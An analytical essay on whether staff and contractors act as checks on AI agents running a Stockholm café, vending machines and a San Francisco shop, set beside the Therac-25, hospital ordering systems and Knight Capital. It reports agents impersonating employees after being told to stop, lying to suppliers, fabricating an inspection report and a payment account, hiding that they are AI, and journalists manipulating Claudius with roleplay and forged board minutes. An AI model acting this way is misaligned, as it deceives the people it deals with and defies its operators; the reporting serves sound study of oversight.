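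The AI agent Mona wrote to Stockholm's alcohol licensing department in the name of an Andon Labs employee because it reasoned that officials would answer a human faster. After somebody told it to stop, it did the same in another colleague's name. An official who relied on either email would have held the wrong person responsible. A genuine signature is better evidence of who is responsible, but it offers little protection if the person signs whatever the agent prepares.

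### Messages, promises and false documents

Manual work with goods cannot stop a mistake that takes effect when someone reads a message. For a time, Claudius told customers to send payments to a Venmo account that it had made up. Anyone who followed the instruction could have sent money to a stranger or to nobody. The Andon Labs employees who stocked the refrigerator had no reason to come across the mistake, because it did not affect the drinks or the shelves.

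An agent's promises and lies can also do damage before any goods move. In an earlier vending simulation, an agent told customers it would issue refunds and never did, and it lied to suppliers about competitors' prices to bargain with them, according to Daily Sabah. The customers and suppliers were simulated, but a real supplier might have lowered its price because of the lie, and its driver would then have delivered stock that had nothing wrong with it.

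A false document can take the place of a manual step. Lukas Petersson asked an agent for a vending machine's latest monthly safety inspection, which did not exist. The agent produced a link and a summary, dated 31 July 2025, that listed minor wear on the cabinet hinges and no fire hazards. A real inspection requires somebody to go and look at the machine, and an owner who believed the summary would have thought somebody had already done so.

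The café's application for outdoor seating shows how little physical work an official document may need. Mona applied through the Swedish police's online service and enclosed a sketch of the area that it had generated itself, although it had never seen the street outside. Staff did not have to measure the pavement. They did not have to log in or sign either, because the service did not ask for BankID, the electronic identification that Swedes use to prove who they are online. A person who had to submit the sketch might have checked it against the street first.

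The police sent the application back for revision, and Mona later obtained the permit. Their review was designed to catch bad applications, but it used an official's time to find a mistake that anyone at the café could have seen. When Mona made a mistake in an order, it often sent the supplier several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change it. The delay before dispatch gave Mona time to correct the order, but the supplier's staff also had to deal with the corrections.

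In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) objects that experiments like this take time from people who never agreed to take part. He considers the café's demands on suppliers and the police worse than a single unwanted email. He thinks the operators should keep a human in the loop for any outgoing action that affects other people.

Each of these demands was small. Human café owners also submit poor drawings and change their orders, and the police and suppliers deal with them as part of their jobs. But drawing a bad plan takes the owner's time too, which discourages them from sending many. An agent can generate another sketch with almost no effort, so most of the work falls on the person who has to read it. Andon Labs describes the café as a controlled environment for finding failures before agents operate without oversight. The baristas chose the job and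 are paid for it, so that description fits them better than it fits the police.

Willison's remedy would restore a check that purely digital work lacks. Andon Labs used such a check in 2025, when a human reviewer stopped a vending agent's email to MIT. If anyone reviewed Mona's messages in Stockholm, they did not stop the sketch or the emails sent in colleagues' names.

Without such a review, an agent's own incompetence may be the main limit on how many people its messages reach. In the AI Village, a project that gives agents their own computers and open-ended goals, four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that most of the emails contained errors or inventions, such as a claim that a charity had adopted a tool it had turned down. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents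 had also invented most of the addresses. The project has since told its agents not to send unsolicited email. A model that made the same claims but looked up the right addresses could have misled several times as many people.

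## Whether the people who do the physical work stop bad orders

To stop an agent's bad order, a worker has to see the detail that makes it bad, such as the price or quantity, in time to act. The worker also has to know that the detail is wrong, have the authority to refuse, and be able to refuse without losing pay or their job. Dowell's rule that a protection layer must detect, decide and deflect covers the first three requirements but not the last, because equipment such as a relief valve can't be penalized for acting.

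In the businesses that agents ran in 2025 and 2026, the people who handled the goods usually lacked at least one of these things. A reporter at the *Wall Street Journal* seems to have had all of them, but the agent's order for a PlayStation still went through.

### The *Wall Street Journal* machine

In mid-November 2025, the reporter Joanna Stern agreed to host a vending machine that Anthropic's agent Claudius would run. The machine was a cabinet with a touch screen and a refrigerator bolted to the side. It had no sensors, door locks or robotics, so Stern received every delivery, stocked the shelves and logged what was inside, according to her account, which To Vima republished.

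Claudius followed its rules while only a handful of colleagues could write to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the Slack channel. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a free-for-all meant to last a day. Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, then cited an invented company rule and demanded that it stop charging, so Claudius cut every price to zero. Around the same time, it bought a PlayStation 5, a live betta fish and some bottles of wine, all of which arrived and went to staff for free. By then the business was more than $1,000 in the red.

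A live fish is hard to overlook, but the agent had already bought it by the time Stern received it. She had a better chance to stop the order earlier, because the first version of the experiment required her to approve each purchase. The agent bought the PlayStation, the fish and the wine during that version, so a human approved all three if everyone kept to the arrangement. Stern writes only that Claudius approved them, after colleagues had talked it into buying the console for "marketing purposes", and does not describe her own part.

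On paper, she met all four conditions: she presumably saw each request before any money left the account, she knew that office vending machines don't sell games consoles, she could decline, and Claudius had no power over her job. But she had little reason to decline. Anthropic's red team, the staff who stress-test its models, wanted to see what would happen when an agent had money and autonomy, and buying a PlayStation made for a better test and a better article than buying more soda. The four conditions make a refusal possible, but the person must also want to refuse. A shopkeeper spending their own money probably would, so the episode is weak evidence about ordinary shops.

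Stern may have refused other purchases. Claudius offered to buy stun guns, pepper spray, cigarettes and underwear, and it nearly secured fresh emu eggs. Stern does not mention any of these arriving or say what prevented it. A supplier might instead have declined, or Claudius might have dropped the idea.

After a week, Anthropic introduced a second version, which ran on the newer model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reported to another agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Under the new $80 threshold, a PlayStation would still have needed Stern's approval, but a betta fish, which usually sells for far less, would not.

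For a while Claudius rejected price cuts and special requests. Long then showed it a forged document saying the business was a public-benefit corporation with a mission to spread fun among the newspaper's employees. She also showed it invented minutes of a board meeting that had suspended Cash's approval powers and all sales for profit. Claudius told Cash, which resisted at first but then accepted the news, and everything was free again.

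Any person in the newsroom could have exposed the forgery in a sentence, but changing a price required neither a delivery nor Stern's approval. Cash was supposed to supervise Claudius, but it got its information about the board from Claudius, which Long had just fooled, so its judgment was not independent of Claudius's mistake.

The human steps did more good afterwards. The newsroom returned the PlayStation, which presumably recovered much of the price. It kept the fish.

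### What the baristas saw, and when

The Stockholm café's baristas knew things that its agent, Mona, did not. They knew the kitchen well enough to explain why 120 eggs were useless there. They also knew that canned tomatoes don't belong in a fresh sandwich. Mona ordered 22.5 kilograms of them for the sandwiches when fresh tomatoes kept spoiling.

Their knowledge came into play too late. In the cases that Andon Labs and reporters describe, the baristas objected to something Mona had already ordered, and often to something already in the storeroom. They put the strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and called it the "Hall of Shame". Besides the napkins and gloves, it held nine litres of coconut milk and a supply of industrial-sized rubbish bags, according to the Andon Labs post that Willison quotes. "Ordering isn't really her strong suit," the barista Kajetan Grzelczak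 told the news agency AFP, in Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*

An objection made after a bad order arrives can still help prevent another. A barista who finds thousands of napkins can ask Mona not to buy more, although an agent that forgets its old orders may also forget the request. It is unclear whether the shelf affected Mona's later orders.

A person who receives deliveries can refuse a bad one, but that doesn't help when the agent forgets to order. Landymore reports that Mona ordered too much bread on some days and missed the order deadline on others, which forced the baristas to take sandwiches off the menu. Someone would have to know what should be ordered and remind the agent before the deadline.

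Mona already sent the staff their instructions over Slack, so it could have posted each unusual order there and waited for an answer before sending it to the wholesaler. With little extra work, this would have let the baristas see these orders and reject them. But it would have slowed down ordering, and Mona was already missing deadlines.

The café has not made money. By 12 May 2026, about a month after opening, it had taken $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on setting up. Tuutti reported that it was still seldom busy in November, and that on many days the fees for running the AI model matched or exceeded its revenue. Bad stock orders cannot explain all of this, since ordering too many napkins doesn't reduce the number of customers. But the lack of customers matters for judging the baristas as a check, because they must have had plenty of time to look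 at what arrived, and staff at a busier café would have less.

### The San Francisco shop

Luna, the agent in charge of Andon Market, once ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom. The surplus 999 went onto the shop floor, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. A worker presumably carried them there, since Luna can't move stock itself.

Whoever opened the delivery would have seen how many toilet seat covers there were, but it was less obvious that the number was a mistake. The covers are cheap and keep for years, and many businesses buy them in bulk. The shop sold candles, art prints and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, so a new employee would have had little idea what Luna would not want to sell. Once Luna had decided to sell the covers, putting them on display was part of the employee's job.

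Employees may also judge an order differently if they believe that a person placed it. They will probably assume that a human manager had a reason for ordering 1,000 covers, but might suspect a mistake if they know that the manager is a language model. Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. It explained that disclosing this would "confuse candidates" and put good ones off before they had read about the role. Claw Times writes that Luna hired its first two employees without telling them it was an AI. They almost certainly found out soon afterward, because customers order by telephone from an AI.

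The hiring process gave Luna little chance to find out whether applicants would speak up. It offered some of them work after one phone call of five to 15 minutes. It turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience, though they might have been better than most at recognising a language model's mistakes.

Staff at the shop could not make a sale without Luna. In June 2026, John Torous and Jill Noorily, who work on digital psychiatry at the Beth Israel Deaconess hospital, tried to buy two mugs while Luna was offline. The employee on duty could not take cash, a card, PayPal or Venmo, because nobody had authorised the staff to do so. The visitors then exchanged emails with the shop for about two weeks. Payment links failed, instructions contradicted each other, Luna sometimes did not reply, and the mugs were broken when they arrived.

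The employee could see the customers, the mugs and the money, and must have known that the sale was harmless, but lacked only the authority to make it. The arrangement fails safely because no money changes hands while the agent is down, but it isn't a check on bad sales because it stops good ones too.

A shop could forbid its clerks to take payments and still let them send back a delivery or cancel an order, but it is unclear whether Luna's staff can do either. Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026) reports that at least one employee, a part-timer who had worked there since the opening, was concerned that Luna was not running the store profitably. The shop's balance had by then fallen from $100,000 to $61,200, according to Ynet News' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. Unlike nurses and pharmacists who question a doctor's order, a clerk who doubts an order for toilet seat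 covers has no training or professional duty to support the objection.

### The first dismissal

Staff who challenge an agent may also wonder what it can do to them. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna added stricter phone rules to the employee handbook after it saw a worker on the shop's cameras using a phone during a slow hour. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs called the moment "dystopian".

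The dismissal of one of Luna's workers became public in August 2026. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) presented it as an early glimpse of life under an AI boss. The details suggest that Luna was very reluctant to act. Its handbook required a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, and dismissal if the lateness continued. According to TechFeed, the worker was late 17 times, once delaying the shop's opening by 68 minutes. Luna formally recorded six of these late arrivals and let the other 11 pass.

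Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the handbook and reconsider the worker's position. Luna proposed a verbal warning. A researcher then pointed out that the worker had already had several formal conversations, including a written warning. Luna went through the whole record only after this correction. It then recommended dismissal, with a final warning and a two-week improvement plan as an alternative. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal.

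The lab's review could do little to protect the worker from a wrong decision by Luna, because the lab had already steered Luna towards that decision. Human approval is weaker evidence of a check when the people approving a decision also prompted it. The outcome could still be fair. Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner, and few people would disagree after 17 late arrivals.

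Luna also gave ignored instructions as a reason for the dismissal. Nothing indicates that a careful worker should have refused them. Still, a manager that treats ignoring an instruction as misconduct has to distinguish laziness from justified refusal, and Luna needed help even to remember its own rule on lateness.

Reports conflict on how the staff felt about their manager. Ynet News, retelling Perrigo's article, writes that workers found having an AI boss "nauseating" and "disgusting". The employee who spoke to Pirate Wires said it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and called Luna "a damn near non-entity". His colleague's dismissal had not unsettled him, partly because he had found the colleague unreliable and strange to work with. He was only one employee, but Andon Labs' records also suggest lenient management. Luna and Mona together approved all 26 leave requests they received.

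Fear of Luna was therefore probably not the main reason bad orders got through. The workers' lack of say in what the shop bought seems a better explanation, and this also applies to the café.

Later models may be less lenient. Andon Labs replayed the dismissal case three times with each of seven models. Four recommended dismissal every time, and more capable models tended to recommend it more consistently, although GPT-5.6 Terra never did. Three runs per model is a small sample, and the replays tested only how strictly the models treat lateness. Testing how they respond to a worker who refuses a bad order would be easy and more useful here.

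### Bengt and the gym

The baristas and shop assistants at least come back the next day and can see what their last delivery led to, while a worker an agent hires online for a single job usually can't see the results.

Andon Labs' office agent, Bengt, had a computer with full internet access, a telephone and a camera. When the company asked it to assemble a gym in the office, it searched online for someone to do the work. A man named Vadim turned up by the end of the week. Bengt called him with instructions, watched his progress through the camera, paid him ten times the minimum wage and left an excellent review. Bengt did not mention that it was an AI or that it was watching.

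Andon Labs called Vadim afterwards and learned that he had already guessed Bengt was an AI, because it "sounded like a bot" on the phone. He thought it was funny and had no complaints. Booking had been easy and payment fast, and he said gig work was already fairly autonomous. The company considered the lack of disclosure a mistake and said it would make sure Bengt disclosed both facts next time.

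Since assembling a gym is harmless, the episode can't show whether Vadim would have refused a harmful job. It does show that a worker may recognise an AI client and carry on without asking who is behind it, which is reasonable when the job is harmless. Vadim was paid generously, and such pay would have made a harmful job harder to walk away from.

### RentAHuman

RentAHuman, a website that Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched on 1 February 2026, lets agents hire people through an API. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) describes the procedure. An agent searches a directory of people by location and hourly rate, then either messages one of them or posts a "bounty", a job anyone can apply for. The site holds the agent's money while the worker does the job. The worker uploads proof, usually a photograph with a verified time or place, and the site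 releases the payment once the agent accepts the proof.

Liteplo describes this as turning humans into API endpoints, the addresses where a program sends requests. For the agent, hiring someone to fetch a parcel is then much like requesting weather data from a server. A person still does the work and can decline, but the agent no longer has to persuade anyone in a conversation that might raise questions.

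By March 2026 nearly 600,000 people had registered, and Tani said more than 5,500 jobs had been completed. In one job, which the site used for publicity, a worker stood in public with a sign announcing that an AI had paid for it. *RentAHuman*, the company's profile on the website of its investor Y Combinator, lists other work it has handled: recording household chores to train robots, photographing the inside of shops, finding people for a video shoot, organising a local event and picking up supplies. The profile also lists an AI-managed laundromat among the company's current experiments.

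These are the founders' own figures and descriptions, and many advertised jobs may never have found a worker. For example, The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes a client at the launch that wanted someone to collect a registered package from a post office, but does not report whether anyone did. Reece Rogers, a journalist at *Wired*, got no work there even at $5 an hour, and found that start-up founders were micromanaging some of the supposedly independent bots to promote their companies. Some of the 5,500 jobs may therefore have come from people rather than autonomous agents.

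The misuse Becher reports mostly threatens the workers themselves. *Business Insider* found listings that looked like cryptocurrency scams, and scammers remained a problem on the site. Workers have a strong motive to spot a job that will cheat them, but they have less motive and usually less information when the victim is somebody else.

The way the site pays also discourages refusal. A worker who stops halfway because a job looks wrong has no photograph of the finished job to submit, and the agent that gave the order decides whether the photograph is good enough. The photograph can show that the worker followed the order, but not whether the agent should have given it. In March there were more than 50 registered workers for every open bounty, so anyone who turned a job down could expect somebody else to take it.

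### Jobs split among strangers

Suppose a burglar tells an AI agent to hire people to prepare for a break-in. One person photographs the back door of a house, another notes when the lights go out, and a third collects a parcel containing a copied key. Each job resembles ordinary work for an estate agent, a lighting surveyor or a courier. All three workers could be careful and honest and still have no reason to refuse, because only someone who knew about all the jobs would see the harm.

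It might seem that hiring more people would create more chances for somebody to object. If n workers each refuse with probability p, independently of each other, the chance that at least one refuses is:

chance of at least one refusal = 1 − (1 − p)^n

But splitting the job lowers p, the chance that each worker refuses, because each part looks harmless on its own. In an invented example, a single worker who sees the whole plan refuses 50% of the time, while ten strangers who each see a tenth of it each refuse 2% of the time. The chance that at least one of the ten refuses is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%, compared with 50% for the single worker.

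Replacing people who refuse makes the plan much less likely to fail. If the agent offers each refused task to a second and then a third person, a task fails only when all three refuse, and the probability of that is 0.02^3, or eight in a million. Across ten tasks, the chance that the plan fails is less than one in 10,000. A refusal then does little more than delay the agent, unless the person who refused also reports the job to someone who can connect it with the others.

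This assumes that each refusal is independent and that willing workers are always available. Those assumptions are closer to the truth on a site with 590,000 workers than in a village. It also concerns only harms that nobody can see from one part of the job. A stranger can spot a mistake in their own part as well as anyone. Luna once picked a painter in Afghanistan to paint the front of its San Francisco shop, apparently because it had trouble with a menu of locations. A painter could have seen the problem without knowing anything else about the business.

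The same loss can occur when an agent is not trying to hide anything. It may split a job because that is cheaper, or because no single worker is free for long enough. The platform could in principle check all the jobs that one client posts for suspicious combinations, but a client who spread them over several platforms or accounts would defeat that too.

### Why the formal employer matters

A permanent employer can give workers protections that a stranger on a platform lacks. Because Andon Labs formally employs the staff at Andon Market, a worker who refuses one of Luna's orders still gets paid that month. The worker can also complain to a human who can see the shop's other orders and overrule the agent. On RentAHuman, by contrast, the client that gives the order also decides whether the worker has earned the money.

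An employer's legal duties give it a reason to check an agent's decisions closely. Luna once approved a seven-day run of shifts that may have violated California's labour law. If it did, Andon Labs would be liable, because an AI agent cannot be. But this safeguard is limited, since having a company responsible for Luna did not prevent the approval.

How much protection the staff get depends on when the employer steps in. Andon Labs says it overrules the agent only if a decision is illegal or unethical, and an order for 1,000 toilet seat covers is neither. According to Ynet News, Petersson said the lab designed its oversight to let the system show what it could do, not to steer its decisions in real time. The shop's losses are therefore partly a cost of running an experiment, as the PlayStation was in the newsroom. An ordinary owner would have stopped more of these purchases, and would presumably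 have wanted the staff to help.

An employer can block an agent's hiring recommendation by setting a firm condition, as Andon Labs did when Luna was looking for the dismissed worker's replacement. Luna recommended a candidate whose application contained several warning signs, and models did the same in all 21 replays of the case, interpreting frequent job changes as broad experience. When Andon Labs reminded the models of what the dismissed worker had done, they recommended checking references first in 18 of the 21 replays. Luna could not reach any of the candidate's referees, but it still gave the candidate a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring, as the models did in 17 of the 21 replays. Andon Labs then required at least one successful reference check, and the candidate did not get the job.

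This is a clear case of people stopping an agent's decision in time, whereas most of the baristas' objections came too late. But the employer created this control deliberately, after seeing the agent ignore a warning. A co-worker on the trial shift might also have had doubts, but could hardly have imposed such a condition. The purchaser who never bought the $5 MacBooks was also on Andon Labs' side of the transaction. The best example of a refusal by people doing the physical work is the baristas' refusal to cook the eggs, but the café had already bought the eggs by then.

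Andon Labs will not always be the employer. In November 2026, *AI로 카페·마켓 굴려본 안돈 랩스, '파이온' 대기자 모집…"사업, AI에 맡겨보실래요?* (유, 2026) reported that the company was recruiting business owners for Pion's waiting list. If those owners employ the staff, they will decide whether a worker who questions an order has anyone to turn to. Andon Labs has a reason to listen because it studies agents' mistakes for a living, but an owner who lets an agent run the shop to save time may not want to hear from the staff about every strange delivery.

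## Checks that earlier automation removed by accident

It is hard to tell what a manual step prevents while it is still in place. In radiotherapy, hospital prescribing and stock trading, engineers automated work that people or simple hardware had done, and investigators later worked out what had gone wrong and which protections were missing.

### A radiotherapy machine without its interlocks

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), installed eleven in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, pieced together the causes from lawsuits and regulators' files.

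The machine could treat a patient with either electrons or X-rays. For electrons, magnets spread a fairly weak beam over the treatment area. For X-rays, a beam about 100 times as strong hit a target, and a cone-shaped filter evened out the resulting X-rays. A turntable brought the right equipment into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on without the right equipment in place, it could kill the patient.

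The previous model, the Therac-20, offered the same choice and ran some of the same software. AECL and a French partner had built it around an older machine that clinics had used without a computer. They kept that machine's protective circuits and interlocks, which block the beam unless the equipment is in a safe state. For the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of this protection and did not duplicate all the hardware. The company did this deliberately, but it did not know that the hardware had been masking a programming fault.

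The fault was discovered in Tyler, Texas, in the spring of 1986. An operator preparing an electron treatment typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, moved the cursor up to change it to "e", and pressed the return key to skip through the other entries. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software missed any correction made entirely within that time. The turntable could then be set for electrons while the beam was still set for X-rays. The patient should have received 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation). Simulations later suggested that he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. He died five months after the accident. Three weeks after his accident, the same operator made the same quick correction for another patient, who died within a month.

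The Therac-20 had the same fault. Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiotherapy centre in Chicago, had noticed that his machine blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class of students started using it, sometimes three times a week, and then ran normally for months. After he heard about Tyler, he found that the students' unusual ways of editing the screen triggered the same bug. The protective circuits had kept the beam from turning on, so the only effects were blown fuses and lost time.

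Engineers had fitted these interlocks as a deliberate safety control to keep a dangerous beam away from patients. The interlocks worked whether the danger came from a worn part or an undiscovered programming error.

AECL had also removed some of the operator's typing. The operator set the treatment field size and machine angle by hand in the treatment room, then entered the same settings and the prescription at a console outside. The computer allowed treatment only if the two sets of values matched. Operators complained that this took too long, so before installing the first machine, AECL changed the software to copy the value from the treatment room when the operator pressed the return key.

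Comparing retyped values with the originals was a designed control against wrong settings. Letting operators copy the values instead weakened it, because a copied value always matches the original. Retyping also took time, and that delay was an incidental control against a timing fault that nobody knew about. An operator who had to retype every value could hardly have corrected the mode and finished the page within eight seconds. Fritz Hager, the physicist at the Tyler hospital, had to practice before he could work fast enough to reproduce the fault at will. Slow typing did not trigger the fault, and an AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained that speed mattered.

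Retyping would not have prevented every overdose. At a hospital in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987, a different fault let the beam come on while the turntable was in the position for a lamp that staff use to line up the patient. An AECL manager said that the changes the company had planned after Tyler would have prevented this accident, but nobody had installed them in the nine months since Tyler.

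After the second Tyler accident, AECL first tried to make operators retype prescriptions again. It told clinics to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape the switch open, so that an operator who made a mistake would have to re-enter the whole prescription. Retyping was now a deliberate safety control, but AECL did not describe the defect or the danger in its letter to clinics. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected the letter for that reason and made AECL send another. Someone who doesn't know why a key is missing may well put it back. Leveson and Turner recommend recording the reasons for design decisions, much as Dowell does for chemical plants.

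### Several readers for one prescription

When a hospital uses paper prescriptions, a doctor writes the order, someone transcribes and verifies it, a pharmacist dispenses the drug, and a nurse gives it to the patient. In 1993, a research group counted how many errors people caught during these steps in 11 units of two Boston hospitals. For six months, nurse investigators visited the units at least daily, asked staff about mistakes, and read patients' charts.

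The group published its results in two papers. *Incidence of adverse drug events and potential adverse drug events* (Bates, Cullen and colleagues, 1995) reported that staff intercepted 48% of ordering errors and no administration errors. *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events* (Leape, Bates and colleagues, 1995) gave figures for all four stages and counted two interceptions at the last stage, administration.

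| Stage at which the error occurred | Errors | Intercepted | Share intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | 130 | 63 | 48% |
| Transcription and verification | 40 | 13 | 33% |
| Dispensing | 38 | 13 | 34% |
| Administration | 126 | 2 | 2% |

Nurses caught 86% of all the errors that were intercepted, and pharmacists caught 12%. Of the 63 ordering errors intercepted, nurses caught 55. A pharmacist and a nurse can each catch a doctor's mistake before it reaches the patient, but nobody is in a position to catch the nurse's. Nurses stopped ten orders for drugs to which the patient had a known allergy, but gave such drugs to five other patients.

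The 48% is the combined catch rate of everyone who handled the order after the doctor, not the rate for any one step. It also depends on how the researchers counted errors. When an overdose reached the patient, they recorded one error each for the doctor, the pharmacist and the nurse, since each could have prevented it. They left out mistakes that could not have injured anyone.

Most of this protection was designed, since hospitals expect nurses and pharmacists to question a wrong dose. But people copied orders mainly so that others could work from them, and the copying also gave one more person a reason to read each order. Transcription and verification also produced 40 of the 334 errors, 29 of them slips or memory lapses, so a hospital that stopped copying orders would lose one person who reads each order but also remove a source of mistakes.

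Electronic ordering removed the step in which someone had to decipher the doctor's handwriting. The doctor enters the order on a screen, and it reaches the pharmacy at once. The software can also warn about allergies and dangerous drug combinations. Bates and colleagues found that nobody had caught about half of the doctors' errors, and this finding became part of the case for these systems.

Koppel, Metlay and colleagues studied what happened to the human checks at a 750-bed teaching hospital that used a computerized ordering system (*Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors*, 2005). They interviewed and shadowed staff, surveyed 261 junior doctors, and identified 22 ways the system made medication errors more likely.

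Doctors at the hospital needed a specialist's approval for antibiotics, and the approval usually lasted three days. On the second day, staff put a reminder sticker on the patient's paper chart. The sticker was a designed control, but it depended on doctors opening the chart to write their orders. Once they ordered on a screen, many missed the sticker, and the treatment lapsed. Of the junior doctors surveyed, 83% had seen such a gap within the past three months. Some gaps went on indefinitely because nobody could tell whether a colleague had stopped the drug on purpose.

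The system moved other checks to people later in the process. It showed allergy warnings only after the doctor had placed the order, and some doctors scrolled past them and relied on the pharmacists. Only the pharmacy's computer gave warnings about drug interactions, so pharmacists had to phone doctors about questionable orders. Both groups said this caused tension. Nurses may also have found it harder to raise a doubt. Nasrollah Ghahramani, a kidney specialist, studied the stress of electronic ordering at a Pennsylvania hospital. He says in Today's Hospitalist's *The brave new world of electronic communications* that junior doctors and nurses seem to talk directly to each other less often since electronic ordering began. Some doctors spend two months on a floor without learning the nurses' names.

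Still, the nurse and the pharmacist remained in the process, and Koppel and colleagues did not measure whether they caught a smaller share of errors than before. The survey asked how often doctors ran into risky situations, not how many patients were injured. Critics quoted by American Medical News (2005) objected that the software dated from the late 1960s and that the hospital no longer used it. The US health research agency, AHRQ, also cautioned that results from one hospital and one product might not apply elsewhere.

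An older study suggests that a new ordering system can depend heavily on the people who check orders after it. *The impact of computerized physician order entry on medication error prevention*, by Bates, Teich and colleagues, followed a hospital's system through several versions in the 1990s. Staff intercepted about 16 potentially harmful errors per 1,000 patient days before the system was introduced, then 31 and 59 in the first two periods afterwards. The increase came mostly from wrong doses of potassium chloride, and the figure fell to 0.5 after programmers revised the screens for that drug. Potentially harmful errors that nobody intercepted fell throughout, from 4.7 per 1,000 patient days to none. The system eventually worked well, but its early versions introduced many new errors, and staff caught most of them because they were still reading the orders.

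### Deaths after a six-day installation

The most alarming result came from the Children's Hospital in Pittsburgh, which installed a commercial ordering system to reduce errors and deaths. Among children whom other hospitals had sent there for specialised care, the share who died rose from 2.8% to 6.57%, as Digital Health's *Increased mortality after drug entry system installed* (2005) reports. Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005), in *Unexpected increased mortality after implementation*, had expected to find lower mortality. Carr and First (2014), in *Computerized order system linked with increased pediatric mortality*, describe the risk of death as more than three times as high, presumably after adjustment for differences between the patients.

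The study compared the 13 months before the change with the five months after it and had no comparison hospital. The five months did not cover every season, and they included the weeks when staff were still learning the software. The hospital also switched over in only six days and changed other routines at the same time, including moving drugs from the bedside to the central pharmacy, which could have delayed treatment with any ordering system. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of the software from the effect of how the hospital introduced it.

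The suspected causes of the rise in deaths are mostly delays, so the rise doesn't show that nurses or pharmacists were missing more errors either. Doctors spent longer entering orders, and drugs took longer to arrive. A commentary in MDedge, apparently about the same hospital, adds that staff could not enter orders for a child who was still on the way, because the child was not yet enrolled in the system. If this is right, the old arrangement had protected children by letting staff prepare early. A delay can be fatal to a child in intensive care, even though in a shop it gives staff time to cancel a bad order.

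Later results were better but mixed. In a study of electronic ordering for hospitalised children, summarised on AHRQ's patient-safety site, PSNet, fewer serious errors reached patients. But the total number of drug injuries did not fall, nor did the rate of dosing errors, which the software was supposed to prevent. At Mission Hospital in North Carolina, the pharmacy rejected significantly fewer orders as unfillable after all the doctors had switched from paper. This improved efficiency, and perhaps safety if patients received their drugs sooner.

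### Four million trades in 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through orders it had not meant to send. The US Securities and Exchange Commission describes the sequence of events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), its order penalising the firm.

Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the exchanges. The router still contained a function that the firm had stopped using in 2003. When the function was in use, a counter kept track of the shares already traded and stopped the router once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to another part of the program without retesting the old function. The move accidentally removed a designed control, but it did no harm while the function stayed off.

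In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new software used the same on-switch as the old function, so when the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server ran the old function, with no counter to stop it. It received 212 small customer orders and sent out millions of its own, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

A clerk who needed ten seconds to place an order could have placed about 270 in the same 45 minutes, not many more than the customers had asked for. Clerks make mistakes too, but they work too slowly to make millions of them in a morning. This limit was incidental, because brokers did not employ clerks to limit losses, and it disappeared when computers took over the work.

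Soon after the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw that an account meant to hold no more than $2 million in shares was growing quickly. But the monitoring program did not show that limit, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. It also had no connection to the router, so exceeding the limit did not stop any orders. Technicians then tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which switched on the old function there as well.

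Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both the shares it had bought and those it had sold without owning them. If these positions built up at an even pace, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so a working automatic limit of $2 million would have halted the router within roughly a second.

US rules already required something similar. The SEC adopted its market access rule in 2010, and the rule applied to Knight from 2011. It requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block orders before they go out if they would exceed a pre-set credit or capital limit, have a clearly wrong price or size, or look like duplicates. The broker must also describe its controls in writing and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case the SEC brought under the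 rule.

A capital limit is more selective than a slow clerk because it lets a program trade at full speed until the money at risk reaches a set amount, whereas the clerk delays good and bad orders alike. But somebody has to choose that amount and connect the limit to the system that sends the orders, while the limit set by the clerk's speed needed no maintenance.

### Who knew about the check

AECL had built the Therac-20 with the interlocks but did not know what they were preventing. The evidence was in Chicago, where fuses blew when students used the machine, but this looked like an electrical nuisance to anyone who had not heard of the Tyler accidents. The Therac-20's software had a good safety record partly because the hardware kept its errors from reaching patients. Leveson and Turner criticise the assumption that reused software is safe because people have already used it extensively.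 Similarly, if a person has always placed an AI agent's orders, the agent's clean record is weak evidence that it is safe, because that person may have been discarding the bad orders.

The hospital check was publicly known, since Leape and colleagues had published the nurses' share of interceptions ten years before the Pittsburgh study. From a catch rate of 48%, a hospital could reasonably conclude that it needed software to catch the other half. It could also conclude, without contradiction, that it should be careful not to disrupt the nurses' checking.

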